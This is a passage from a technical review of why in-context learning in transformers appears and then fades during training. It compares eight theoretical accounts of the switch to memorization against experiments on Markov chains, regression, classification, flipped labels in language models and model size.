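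The minimal model shows which parts affect the limit, but it doesn't predict the value of 7,000. With a single hidden layer, like the decoder in the full transformer, it reaches its limit at about 100 chains. Adding a layer also adds weights, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of size. Each search used runs of 400,000 steps, so very slow learning could be mistaken for a lack of capacity.

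The traced circuit may also be incomplete at high K. Gibson and colleagues identified it in a network trained on 32 chains. With 64 or 128 chains, a network restricted to the same connections no longer performed well, although exchanging task vectors still changed its predictions as expected. The second threshold lies at a much higher K, and they describe an expressivity limit only as its likely cause.

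The same circuit can also generalize. When the minimal model had a task vector of at least about 100 dimensions and was trained on a very large number of chains, it matched 2-Gen on new chains without an induction head. A vector of that size can hold the whole transition table estimated from the context. With few chains, the model memorized them even when the task vector could hold the table. Gibson and colleagues saw the same in the full transformer when they forced its second attention layer to weight all positions equally, which rules out an induction head. All four strategies still appeared once the network's internal vectors had about 100 dimensions.

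## How model size shifts the balance

In Gibson and colleagues' minimal model, a deeper decoder could store many more Markov chains. This suggests that larger networks memorize more and so rely less on context. But size affects more than storage, and experiments that vary it have had mixed results.

### Four effects of size

A larger network may be able to store more tasks, but this favours memorization only if the smaller network lacked the capacity. The upper threshold for Markov chains probably reflects a storage limit, so it should rise with model size. Nguyen and Reddy's MLP could already store all the labels at their threshold, so extra capacity alone would not have moved that threshold.

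A larger network may also memorize faster. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, where memorization time grows as K^0.7, an MLP that memorized twice as fast would raise the threshold by a factor of 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7. If the larger network also learned to copy twice as fast, the threshold would not change.

Larger networks may have a weaker preference for simple solutions. In the Bayesian model of Wurgaft and colleagues, the exponent β represents this preference. In the earlier illustration of switching times, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.2 moves the switch to memorizing from step 2,020 to about step 150 for K = 64 tasks, and from step 577,000 to about step 31,000 for K = 1,024. After 100,000 training steps with 1,024 tasks, the network would still generalize if β were 0.3 but would have memorized if β were 0.2.

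More precise computation in context has the opposite effect. In the gated model of Chan, Chen and colleagues, a cap B on the sharpness of attention prevents perfect copying. In their example with one irrelevant label and label noise, raising B from 1 to 4 increases the number of times an item must be seen before recall beats the sharpest possible copying from about 1,300 to about 4,500. A network that attends more precisely should therefore use the context for longer.

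Theory therefore predicts no single effect of size. The outcome depends on which of these abilities improves most as a network grows.

### Wider MLPs and wider embeddings

Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the MLP's hidden layer (32, 256 or 512 units) while keeping the network's internal vectors at 64 dimensions. In the urn task, wider MLPs memorized at higher values of K. The fitted β fell exponentially with width, which the researchers take as a sign that larger models may penalize complexity less.

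The fit cannot establish that a weaker penalty is the cause. The compressed program sizes are the same at every width, so any effect of width must appear in the fitted parameters. The switching time depends on the complexity penalty divided by γ, the rate at which evidence accumulates. Halving the penalty therefore changes the switching time as much as doubling γ does, and the two can be distinguished only by the steepness of the transition. Storage could also matter, since the narrowest MLP has 4,096 weights, excluding biases, only slightly more than the 3,584 free probabilities of 512 urns with eight types of ball. Three widths are also too few to distinguish an exponential from other decreasing curves.

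In their 2023 experiments on handwritten characters, Singh and colleagues instead widened the embeddings, the vectors that carry information between layers. With wider vectors, ICL peaked higher and declined more gradually. They had expected this to happen if copying and recall compete for space in those vectors.

To test whether wider vectors simply made networks better at in-context learning, Singh and colleagues also trained networks on prompts that only one of the two strategies could solve. Wider vectors improved in-weights learning but did not consistently improve in-context learning. The researchers concluded that the extra width had reduced the competition between the strategies.

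An account based only on storage or speed doesn't easily explain this result, because the wider networks were better at recall and so should have abandoned copying sooner. Wider networks may have less competition for space, or they may copy more precisely. The control experiment could have missed a gain in precision because it measured accuracy, and a small improvement in copying can lower the loss without changing accuracy. Unrelated vectors also overlap less in higher dimensions, which could reduce interference from accidental matches in attention.

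Depth had no consistent effect. ICL peaked lower in the 18-layer network than in the 12-layer one, and it declined at a similar rate at all depths. The number of weights alone is therefore a poor predictor of the balance. Widening the MLP mainly adds storage, whereas widening the embedding also gives the two strategies more room to coexist. This may be why the two width experiments disagree.

### Tiny networks that extrapolate

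In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) found an abrupt change between two very small transformers. They trained character-level networks on the sums and differences of pairs of digits, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7, and then tested the networks on each of those four ten times. In a separate experiment, they trained the same designs on 50 statements about capital cities.

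| Parameters in the arithmetic network | Accuracy on all arithmetic | Correct answers to held-out problems | Recall of capitals after separate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 100% | 40 of 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

A network that scores 98% has solved every problem except the held-out ones. The largest network still solved none of those after 1.5 million training steps. The pattern also persisted when Barron and White gave all the networks the same weight decay and removed dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

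A rough calculation makes a storage limit plausible. The 196 training problems have answers among 19 possible values, so storing the answers takes about 830 bits. At the 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter that Nguyen, Norman and Reddy measured in other transformers, the smallest network could store 730 to 1,460 bits and the next one 2,630 to 5,260. The smallest network was therefore close to its limit, while the larger ones had capacity left over.

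But a storage limit did not guarantee generalization. When Barron and White trained the networks on arithmetic and capitals together, the two smallest solved no held-out problems, though both seem to have lacked capacity. The smallest reached only 31% on addition and 39% on subtraction, and the next smallest recalled 88% of the capitals, down from 100%.

The test of generalization was also narrow, with only four problems. Barron and White reported scores from the best point in training, which they chose using a measure that included those problems. On new problems with numbers up to 19, the smallest network scored 0% on addition and 4.75% on subtraction. Barron and White call its ability narrow extrapolation. The prompts contained no examples to learn from, so the experiment compares learning a rule in the weights with memorizing answers there. It supports the idea that spare capacity encourages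 memorization, but it does not measure ICL.

### A network that cannot store the tasks

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a task-diversity threshold for a network whose number of weights does not grow with K. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, the step that turns comparisons into positive weights that sum to one. For linear regression, their simplified network predicts

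$$\hat y = x_q^\top A\,S + (b\cdot x_q)\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i^2, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i$$

Training sets only the d-by-d matrix A and the vector b. The prediction is linear in both, so Lu and colleagues could solve for the trained values exactly instead of following gradient descent. They then let d go to infinity, with K and N growing in proportion to d and the number of training prompts n in proportion to d².

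They measured generalization as the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. This gap is zero for ridge regression. For very long contexts and very large training sets, with the ratio c = n/(Nd) held fixed, they found

$$\text{gap} = \begin{cases} \left(1 - \dfrac{K}{d}\right)\left(1 + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\,c\right) & K < d \\[2ex] 0 & K > d \end{cases}$$

Without label noise, the gap is 1 − K/d. With 50 tasks in 100 dimensions, the training tasks span only half of the directions a new task can have. The network learns to infer a task from S only along those directions, so it misses half of the variance in the answers on new tasks. The gap closes once K exceeds d, because the training tasks then span every direction. When the context is shorter, the gap shrinks gradually instead, roughly as 1/K for large K.

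This supports the idea that the threshold comes from the model's limited capacity. A single matrix has to fit all the training tasks, and when there are enough of them, a matrix that fits them all also works for new ones. The formula describes a fully trained network, so more training steps cannot restore memorization. For dMMSE, by contrast, Lu and colleagues show that K would have to grow exponentially with d before the gap became small.

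However, linear attention cannot express dMMSE, because dMMSE uses exponential weights and the formula above contains only simple products of the prompt's numbers. Below K = d, the network fails on new tasks because it has never learned some of the directions, much like the kernel learner at degree 3, and not because it is retrieving tasks from a list. The transition at K = d is therefore weak evidence of when a network that could memorize would stop doing so. With d = 8, Raventós and colleagues found a threshold above 16,000 tasks.

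Lu and colleagues also trained a nonlinear transformer with two attention layers and two MLPs, using 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. They measured the gap between its performance on new and trained tasks. The curves for the three dimensions roughly coincided when plotted against K/d, the ratio of training tasks to dimensions, and the gap approached zero at K below d. They suggest that a more powerful architecture may need fewer tasks to generalize. If only capacity mattered, it should have needed more. A small gap does not prove good generalization, though, because a network that always outputs zero also has no gap.

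### Flipped labels in language models

Experiments on language models seemed to show the opposite of the MLP-width result. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested five model families from 2020 to 2022, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They gave each model 16 examples per class and reversed the labels, so for example a positive film review carried the label "negative". They scored the answers against the true labels, so accuracy below 50% meant a model was following the reversed examples.

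The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% with correct labels in the prompt to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Smaller models mostly kept giving the usual answers, and no GPT-3 model scored clearly below chance, even at about 175 billion parameters. The PaLM models allow the cleanest comparison of sizes because the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data and procedure.

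In another test, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". Larger models again performed better. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models scored near chance, while the largest scored well above it.

Training mattered as well as size. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM further trained on tasks phrased as instructions, handled unrelated labels better than PaLM, but its accuracy never fell below chance when the labels were flipped. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels at every model size, although the training data included none.

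Training data diversity can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues ran their swapped-label test on networks that received image features from a frozen network. Networks trained on 12,800 classes followed the prompt on more than half of the test cases before this ability declined, while those trained on 1,600 classes never did.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports results that agree with the finding for small language models. In its tests, small models matched the inverted label in 51.6% of cases on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. With two possible labels, this is close to guessing, so the examples weakened the models' usual answers without reversing them. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate is zero by definition, because a prediction counts towards it only if it matches both the true label and its opposite.

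### Why larger models might follow the prompt more

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, explain the difference by which features a model can use. In their linear-attention model, size is the rank r of the attention matrix, the number of independent input directions it can use. If the inputs have variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … along the different directions, the best network of rank r gives direction i the weight

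$$v_i = \frac{N}{(N+1)\lambda_i + \sum_j \lambda_j} \quad \text{for } i \le r, \qquad v_i = 0 \quad \text{for } i > r$$

A small network keeps only the directions with the most variance. A larger one also uses the weaker directions, including the noise in them.

Suppose there are two directions with variances 4 and 1, and N = 10. The weights on them are 0.204 and 0.625, but a network of rank 1 ignores the weaker direction. A larger network uses both, which lowers the squared error by 0.625 if the labels are clean. Each unit of label-noise variance offsets about 0.039 of that gain, so the larger network does worse overall only if the noise variance exceeds 16, more than three times the variance of the true answers.

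Shi and colleagues derive a similar result for a nonlinear classification task and report experiments with Llama models that are consistent with it. But the regression model does not explain behaviour when every label is flipped. Its prediction is linear in the labels, so reversing them all reverses the prediction at any rank. The model also has no stored meaning for the labels that a small network could use instead.

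In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023), Jin and colleagues found that shrinking language models harmed their recall of facts before it harmed ICL. This fits the idea that storing many facts requires more capacity than using information in the prompt. It also agrees with the control experiments of Singh and colleagues, in which extra width consistently helped only IWL.

### Following the prompt and generalizing to new tasks

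In the flipped-label test, the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. A test on new tasks measures how well the model performs when the answer isn't stored in its weights. The results can differ because a larger model may be better at both copying from the prompt and recalling from its weights. The table gives an invented example that adds the logits for copying and recall, as Nguyen and Reddy's model does.

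| Model | Copying logit | Recall logit | Probability of the prompt's label, new item | Probability of the prompt's label, flipped known item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Larger | 5 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

The larger model has stored its training labels more firmly, yet it follows flipped labels in a prompt far more often. If recall had strengthened more than copying, the larger model would have followed flipped labels less often, even if it had also become better at new items. A flipped-label score therefore measures the strength of copying relative to recall, not the absolute strength of either.

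The unrelated-label test is harder to reconcile with the toy results, because "foo" and "bar" have no stored meaning to overcome. A model can still use what it knows about sentiment and only has to learn new names for the categories. But Wei and colleagues found that large models were also better at classifying points with an arbitrary linear rule, where knowledge of sentiment helps little. This could be because large models compute more precisely in context. In the toy tasks, even a small transformer can come close to the ideal generalizing predictor, so extra size can improve little except memorization. In many language tasks, small models have far more room to improve at using the prompt.

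Toy experiments also usually train every size for the same number of steps on the same tasks, but developers of language models often train small models on unusually large amounts of data because small models are cheaper to run. Longer training favours memorization in most of the theories, so a small model could lose ICL before a larger one that has had less training for its size. Singh and colleagues raise this risk, but they did not train any language models to test it.

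## How well the accounts predict measured transience

Under all eight accounts, a network can learn ICL and later lose it. The accounts differ on why this happens, how long it takes and whether it always happens. Existing experiments can partly answer why it happens and whether it always does, but they provide little evidence about timing.

### The eight accounts side by side

The table names each account by its main idea. "For ever" means with unlimited training on a finite number of tasks.

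| Account | What triggers the switch | How its time depends on K | Weight decay needed? | Can ICL last for ever? | What was fitted and what was predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Recall becomes more accurate than copying | Proportional to K if items are equally common | No | Yes, if recall never becomes more accurate | No times fitted; predicted that common items switch before rare ones |
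| Circuit efficiency | Recall reaches the same confidence with smaller weights | No formula; no switch above a critical K | Yes, or an implicit preference for small weights | Yes, above the critical K | Never fitted to ICL; predicted ungrokking |
| Learning speed | Memorization removes the error that keeps copying strong | No formula for the fading | Yes, heavier on attention | Yes, without that penalty | Memorization speed measured separately; predicted how the threshold in K grows with N |
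| Shared parts | Recall has a small lasting advantage | No formula | No | Yes, if copying is equally accurate | Constants set by hand; predicted that equal accuracy preserves ICL |
| Free energy | Lower loss outweighs greater complexity | n/log n = Δλ/ΔL | No | No, if memorizing has the lower loss | Complexity estimated; predicted the order of events but not their times |
| Bayesian model | Lower loss outweighs greater complexity | Power law with exponent 1/(1 − α) | No | Only if the loss gap vanishes | Three parameters fitted per map; predicted switching times in longer runs |
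| Kernel theory | The learner picks up higher-degree terms | Later as higher cumulants shrink; no formula for transformers | No | No | Nothing fitted to training curves; predicted that removing cumulants delays memorization |
| Two thresholds | Memorizing beats 2-Gen on the training chains | Proportional to (K₂\* − K)^−2 | Not part of the account | Yes, above K₂\* | Exponent and K₂\* fitted; predicted that slower copying raises the lower threshold |

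Most of the successful predictions in the last column are not about when the switch happens. The Bayesian model comes closest to forecasting that, although the times Wurgaft and colleagues predicted were too early for the largest values of K.

Turnbull and Simon emphasize that they derive transience from the theory alone, without fitting curves to training trajectories. This is an advantage for kernel regression, where their formula gives the whole learning curve. For transformers, however, the theory predicts only which task sets a network will memorize sooner.

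### Where the switching-time laws part

Three of the accounts have a formula that can be compared over a wide range of K. Let ΔS be the complexity penalty on memorizing in the Bayesian model. The laws are then

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}, \qquad t^* = \left(\frac{\Delta S}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}, \qquad \Delta\tau \propto (K_2^* - K)^{-2}$$

To compare the laws, suppose that the ratio of the complexity gap to the loss gap grows as K^0.8, as it did for large K in the earlier illustration of the Bayesian model. Let α = 0.5 and K₂\* = 7,000, count one training example per step, and scale each law so that a network with 1,000 tasks switches after 10,000 steps.

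| Training tasks K | Free energy | Bayesian power law | Divergence at K₂\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5,400 | 3,300 | 8,500 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 18,600 | 30,300 | 14,400 |
| 4,000 | 34,400 | 91,900 | 40,000 |
| 6,000 | 49,200 | 176,000 | 360,000 |
| 6,900 | 55,600 | 220,000 | 36 million |
| 8,000 | 63,400 | 279,000 | never |

The switching time roughly triples between 2,000 and 4,000 tasks under both the power law and the divergence, so measurements in that interval would not distinguish them. Their predictions differ more at lower and higher task counts. From 500 to 1,000 tasks, the time grows by a factor of 3.0 under the power law but only 1.2 under the divergence. From 4,000 to 6,000, it grows by a factor of 1.9 under the power law and 9 under the divergence. The free-energy law gives a factor of about 1.9 for every doubling of the task count across this range.

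An experiment therefore needs some values of K far below the suspected threshold and some close to it. It doesn't need to know α in advance. If the complexity and loss gaps are themselves powers of K, the Bayesian law multiplies the time by the same factor at every doubling, whatever the exponent. Under the divergence, the factor keeps growing. (The calculation leaves out the linear offset in the curve that Gibson and colleagues fitted, which matters most at low K.)

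Even a clear divergence in the switching time would not refute the Bayesian model, which also predicts one if limited capacity closes the loss gap at K₂\*. Researchers could distinguish the free-energy law from the power law by plotting the switching time against the loss gap instead of K. With the complexity gap held fixed, halving the loss gap would raise a switching time of 10,000 to about 22,000 under the free-energy law and to 40,000 under the power law with α = 0.5.

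The published times are also hard to compare because the groups measure different events. Wurgaft and colleagues measure when the model is equally distant from both predictors, and Carroll and colleagues measure when the loss on new tasks is lowest. Gibson and colleagues measure how long after generalization begins the training loss falls below that of 2-Gen.

These events can be far apart in a single run. For squared error, a mixture with weight p on the memorizing predictor has a training loss (1 − p)²ΔL above the minimum. In the earlier Bayesian example with 64 tasks, p was 0.09 after 500 steps, which removes about 18% of the loss gap ΔL, but the outputs did not reach the halfway point until step 2,020. If a network's imprecision raised its loss by slightly less than 18% of the gap, it would therefore pass the test of Gibson and colleagues about four times as early as the test of Wurgaft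 and colleagues.

### When both strategies can reach the same loss

If ΔL is zero, the training data never favours memorizing. The Bayesian formula then reduces to its fixed complexity penalty, and the free-energy formula reduces to a term that grows with log n but never changes sign. Both formulas therefore favour the simpler strategy throughout training and predict no switch. The prediction-error and shared-parts accounts also predict that established copying will last if it is no less accurate than memorizing.

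Circuit efficiency and the learning-speed model do allow a switch in this case, driven by the penalty on the weights.

The clearest evidence comes from networks that see an exact copy of the query in every context. In the 2025 experiments of Singh and colleagues, exact copies were enough to make ICL persist. Nguyen and Reddy saw ICL fade in this setting only under a heavier penalty on attention. The loss gap therefore seems to matter in ordinary training, but an unequal penalty can also cause a switch from ICL to in-weights learning without a loss gap.

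A very small remaining gap could explain why ICL weakened on handwritten characters in the noise-free experiments of Chan, Chen and colleagues. In the free-energy formula with Δλ = 20, reducing the gap ΔL from 0.01 to 0.0001 moves the switch from about 19,800 examples to about 3 million. In the Bayesian formula with α = 0.5, the same reduction delays the switch by a factor of 10,000. If ICL survives a finite run, the gap could therefore be zero or just too small to have caused a switch yet.

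No one seems to have tested the most distinctive prediction of circuit efficiency. With exact copies and equal weight decay on all parts of the network, ICL should fade when K is small and survive when K is large, because only the weight norm of recall grows with K. ICL surviving at every K would be evidence against the account, provided that recall had enough time to form and needed less weight at small K.

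### The same K with different tasks

Turnbull and Simon trained transformers on three different sets of 256 tasks. The transformers memorized their tasks at different times, and one never did during the run. A formula that describes the tasks only by their number must predict the same switching time for all three sets.

The count-based laws come from experiments with randomly generated items and chains. A law in K may work well for such tasks because higher cumulants shrink predictably as a random set grows, but it may fail for deliberately chosen tasks.

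The Bayesian and free-energy accounts fare better, because K affects their predictions only through the gaps in loss and complexity, but they can't easily explain the results either. A file compressor should compress the two mirrored task sets to nearly the same size, so in the Bayesian model the delay would have to come from a smaller loss gap. With α = 0.5, the gap would have to shrink by 42% to triple the switching time.

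Turnbull and Simon also plot the error of dMMSE on new tasks for each set, and argue that the slight differences don't explain when memorization begins. This suggests that the sets have similar memorizing predictors, but the Bayesian formula depends on the loss gap on the training tasks, so comparing losses on those tasks would be a better test. Testing the free-energy account would also require the LLC of networks that have memorized each set. If networks that memorized sets with larger higher-order cumulants had lower LLCs, the account could explain the order in which memorization begins. Otherwise, the kernel theory would explain it better, since it predicted the order from the cumulants.

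### Training without a weight penalty

Without weight decay, circuit efficiency and the learning-speed model no longer include an explicit reason for copying to fade. The accounts that depend on accuracy or loss still predict a switch to memorizing if it does better on the training data.

ICL fades even without weight decay in the 2023 experiments of Singh and colleagues and in the regression experiments of Carroll and colleagues. *Softmax ≥ Linear* adds a case from a new setting but doesn't test any of the eight accounts. It studies how transformers classify points in context, and reproduces transience to check that its simple task behaves like others.

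Each context in this experiment contains 30 labelled points on a sphere in three dimensions, six from each of five classes. Each class has a hidden vector, and a point belongs to the class whose vector is nearest. To make memorization possible, the researchers reused K sets of class vectors throughout training. They measured ICL on contexts with newly drawn class vectors, where memorized sets don't give the answer. They trained a network with one softmax attention layer followed by an MLP, using Adam with its default settings, which normally include no weight decay.

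| Sets of class vectors K | Behaviour on new sets |
|---|---|
| 2 | ICL hardly appears |
| 4, 8 or 16 | ICL appears and then slowly fades |
| 512 or 2,048 | ICL is more persistent |

With 16 sets, accuracy on new sets peaked and then declined, while accuracy on contexts from the training sets continued to improve. Transience therefore does not require an explicit weight penalty in this setting either, although Adam could still implicitly favour some solutions.

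The memorizing predictor has a lower loss here because it has stored the class vectors, so it can use the labelled points to identify the set and then place the boundaries between classes exactly. A network that relies only on the context has to estimate those boundaries from six points per class.

This setting also helps separate two reasons why more tasks delay memorization. In many of the regression and Markov chain experiments, a larger K both makes memorizing more complex and shrinks its loss advantage over generalizing. Here the loss advantage should hardly change, because the ideal memorizer has almost no error at any tested K and the ideal generalizer's error stays about the same. The memorizer's error is so low because a different random set gives the correct label to a given point only one time in five on average, so 30 labelled points nearly always identify the right set, even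 among 2,048.

If so, a shrinking loss gap cannot explain why ICL lasts longer with 512 sets than with 16. Greater complexity could. In the earlier Bayesian illustration, which held the loss gap constant, increasing K from 16 to 1,024 multiplied the switching time by about 140. Slower memorization or limited storage could also delay the switch. The paper shows accuracy and loss curves but no switching times, and it tests no values between 16 and 512, where the switch probably becomes much slower. The data therefore support an effect of K that doesn't come from the loss gap, but they don't show which of the three explanations is correct.

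When ICL peaked, the attention weights resembled a construction that carries out one step of gradient descent on the examples in the context, with some added noise, but by the end of training they no longer did. This change suggests that learning to memorize altered or reused the attention layer, because in a model with independent circuits and no weight penalty, the MLP could take over while the attention circuit stayed intact. This fits the shared-parts account better, although its mechanism, in which two strategies compete for the first of two attention layers, cannot operate in a network with only one. The final weights are also hard to interpret because the MLP processes the output of attention.

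### Beyond the toy transformers

There is little evidence from language models. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) uses weight forgetting to control whether a model relies on in-context or in-weights strategies, and *Softmax ≥ Linear* lists it among the studies that found ICL to be transient. This control is useful in practice, but repeated forgetting would do little to distinguish the accounts, because nearly all of them predict that ICL will last longer if something keeps erasing what the network has memorized.

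Erasing the memorized labels once, late in training, would be a more informative test. In the learning-speed model, losing the labels brings back the error that trains copying, so copying should recover for a while before the network memorizes the labels again. The Bayesian formula depends only on K and the total training time, so it predicts no such recovery. The test may be difficult to run if the memorized labels and the copying circuit share parts of the network, because the labels must be erased without damaging the circuit.

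Gibson and colleagues cite recent work on diffusion models that describes a similar sequence, in which the model generalizes early and memorizes later, at a time that depends on dataset size. If the dataset is larger than a threshold that depends on the model, overfitting disappears even after long training. This supports the idea of a finite K₂\*, but it concerns the memorization of training examples, not a choice between ICL and IWL. *The two clocks and the innovation window* reports that the time before memorization grows almost linearly with dataset size, so each doubling of the dataset multiplies that time by about 2.0 to 2.1. This is close to the values in the free-energy column of the table above, but almost any law can produce a factor of two over a limited range.

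### Tests between groups

Several groups have worked on one another's tasks. Turnbull and Simon use the regression task of Raventós and colleagues, and Wurgaft and colleagues base their classification task on Nguyen and Reddy's. Gibson and colleagues reproduce the Markov chain strategies of Park and colleagues. They also argue that their two thresholds reconcile Nguyen and Reddy's speed account with Lu and colleagues' capacity account, since each account can be correct about a different boundary.

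No one seems to have published a strict test of any of the eight accounts on another group's data. Such a test would fix a theory's parameters in one setting and use them to predict the switching times that a different group measured.

The Markov chain networks would be a good place to start. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that their model could cover the four strategies in this setting if it also modelled whether the network uses state counts or pair counts. They could then fit it to networks with up to about 1,000 chains and predict the switching times for 4,000 and 6,000 chains. If the measured times rose much faster than the formula predicts from the ideal predictors' losses, that would suggest the network's capacity had become important.

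The free-energy and Bayesian accounts also need a direct comparison. Estimating the LLC of Wurgaft and colleagues' networks at different values of K and MLP width would show whether the LLC follows the compressed program size. It would also independently test their suggestion that wider networks penalize complexity less.
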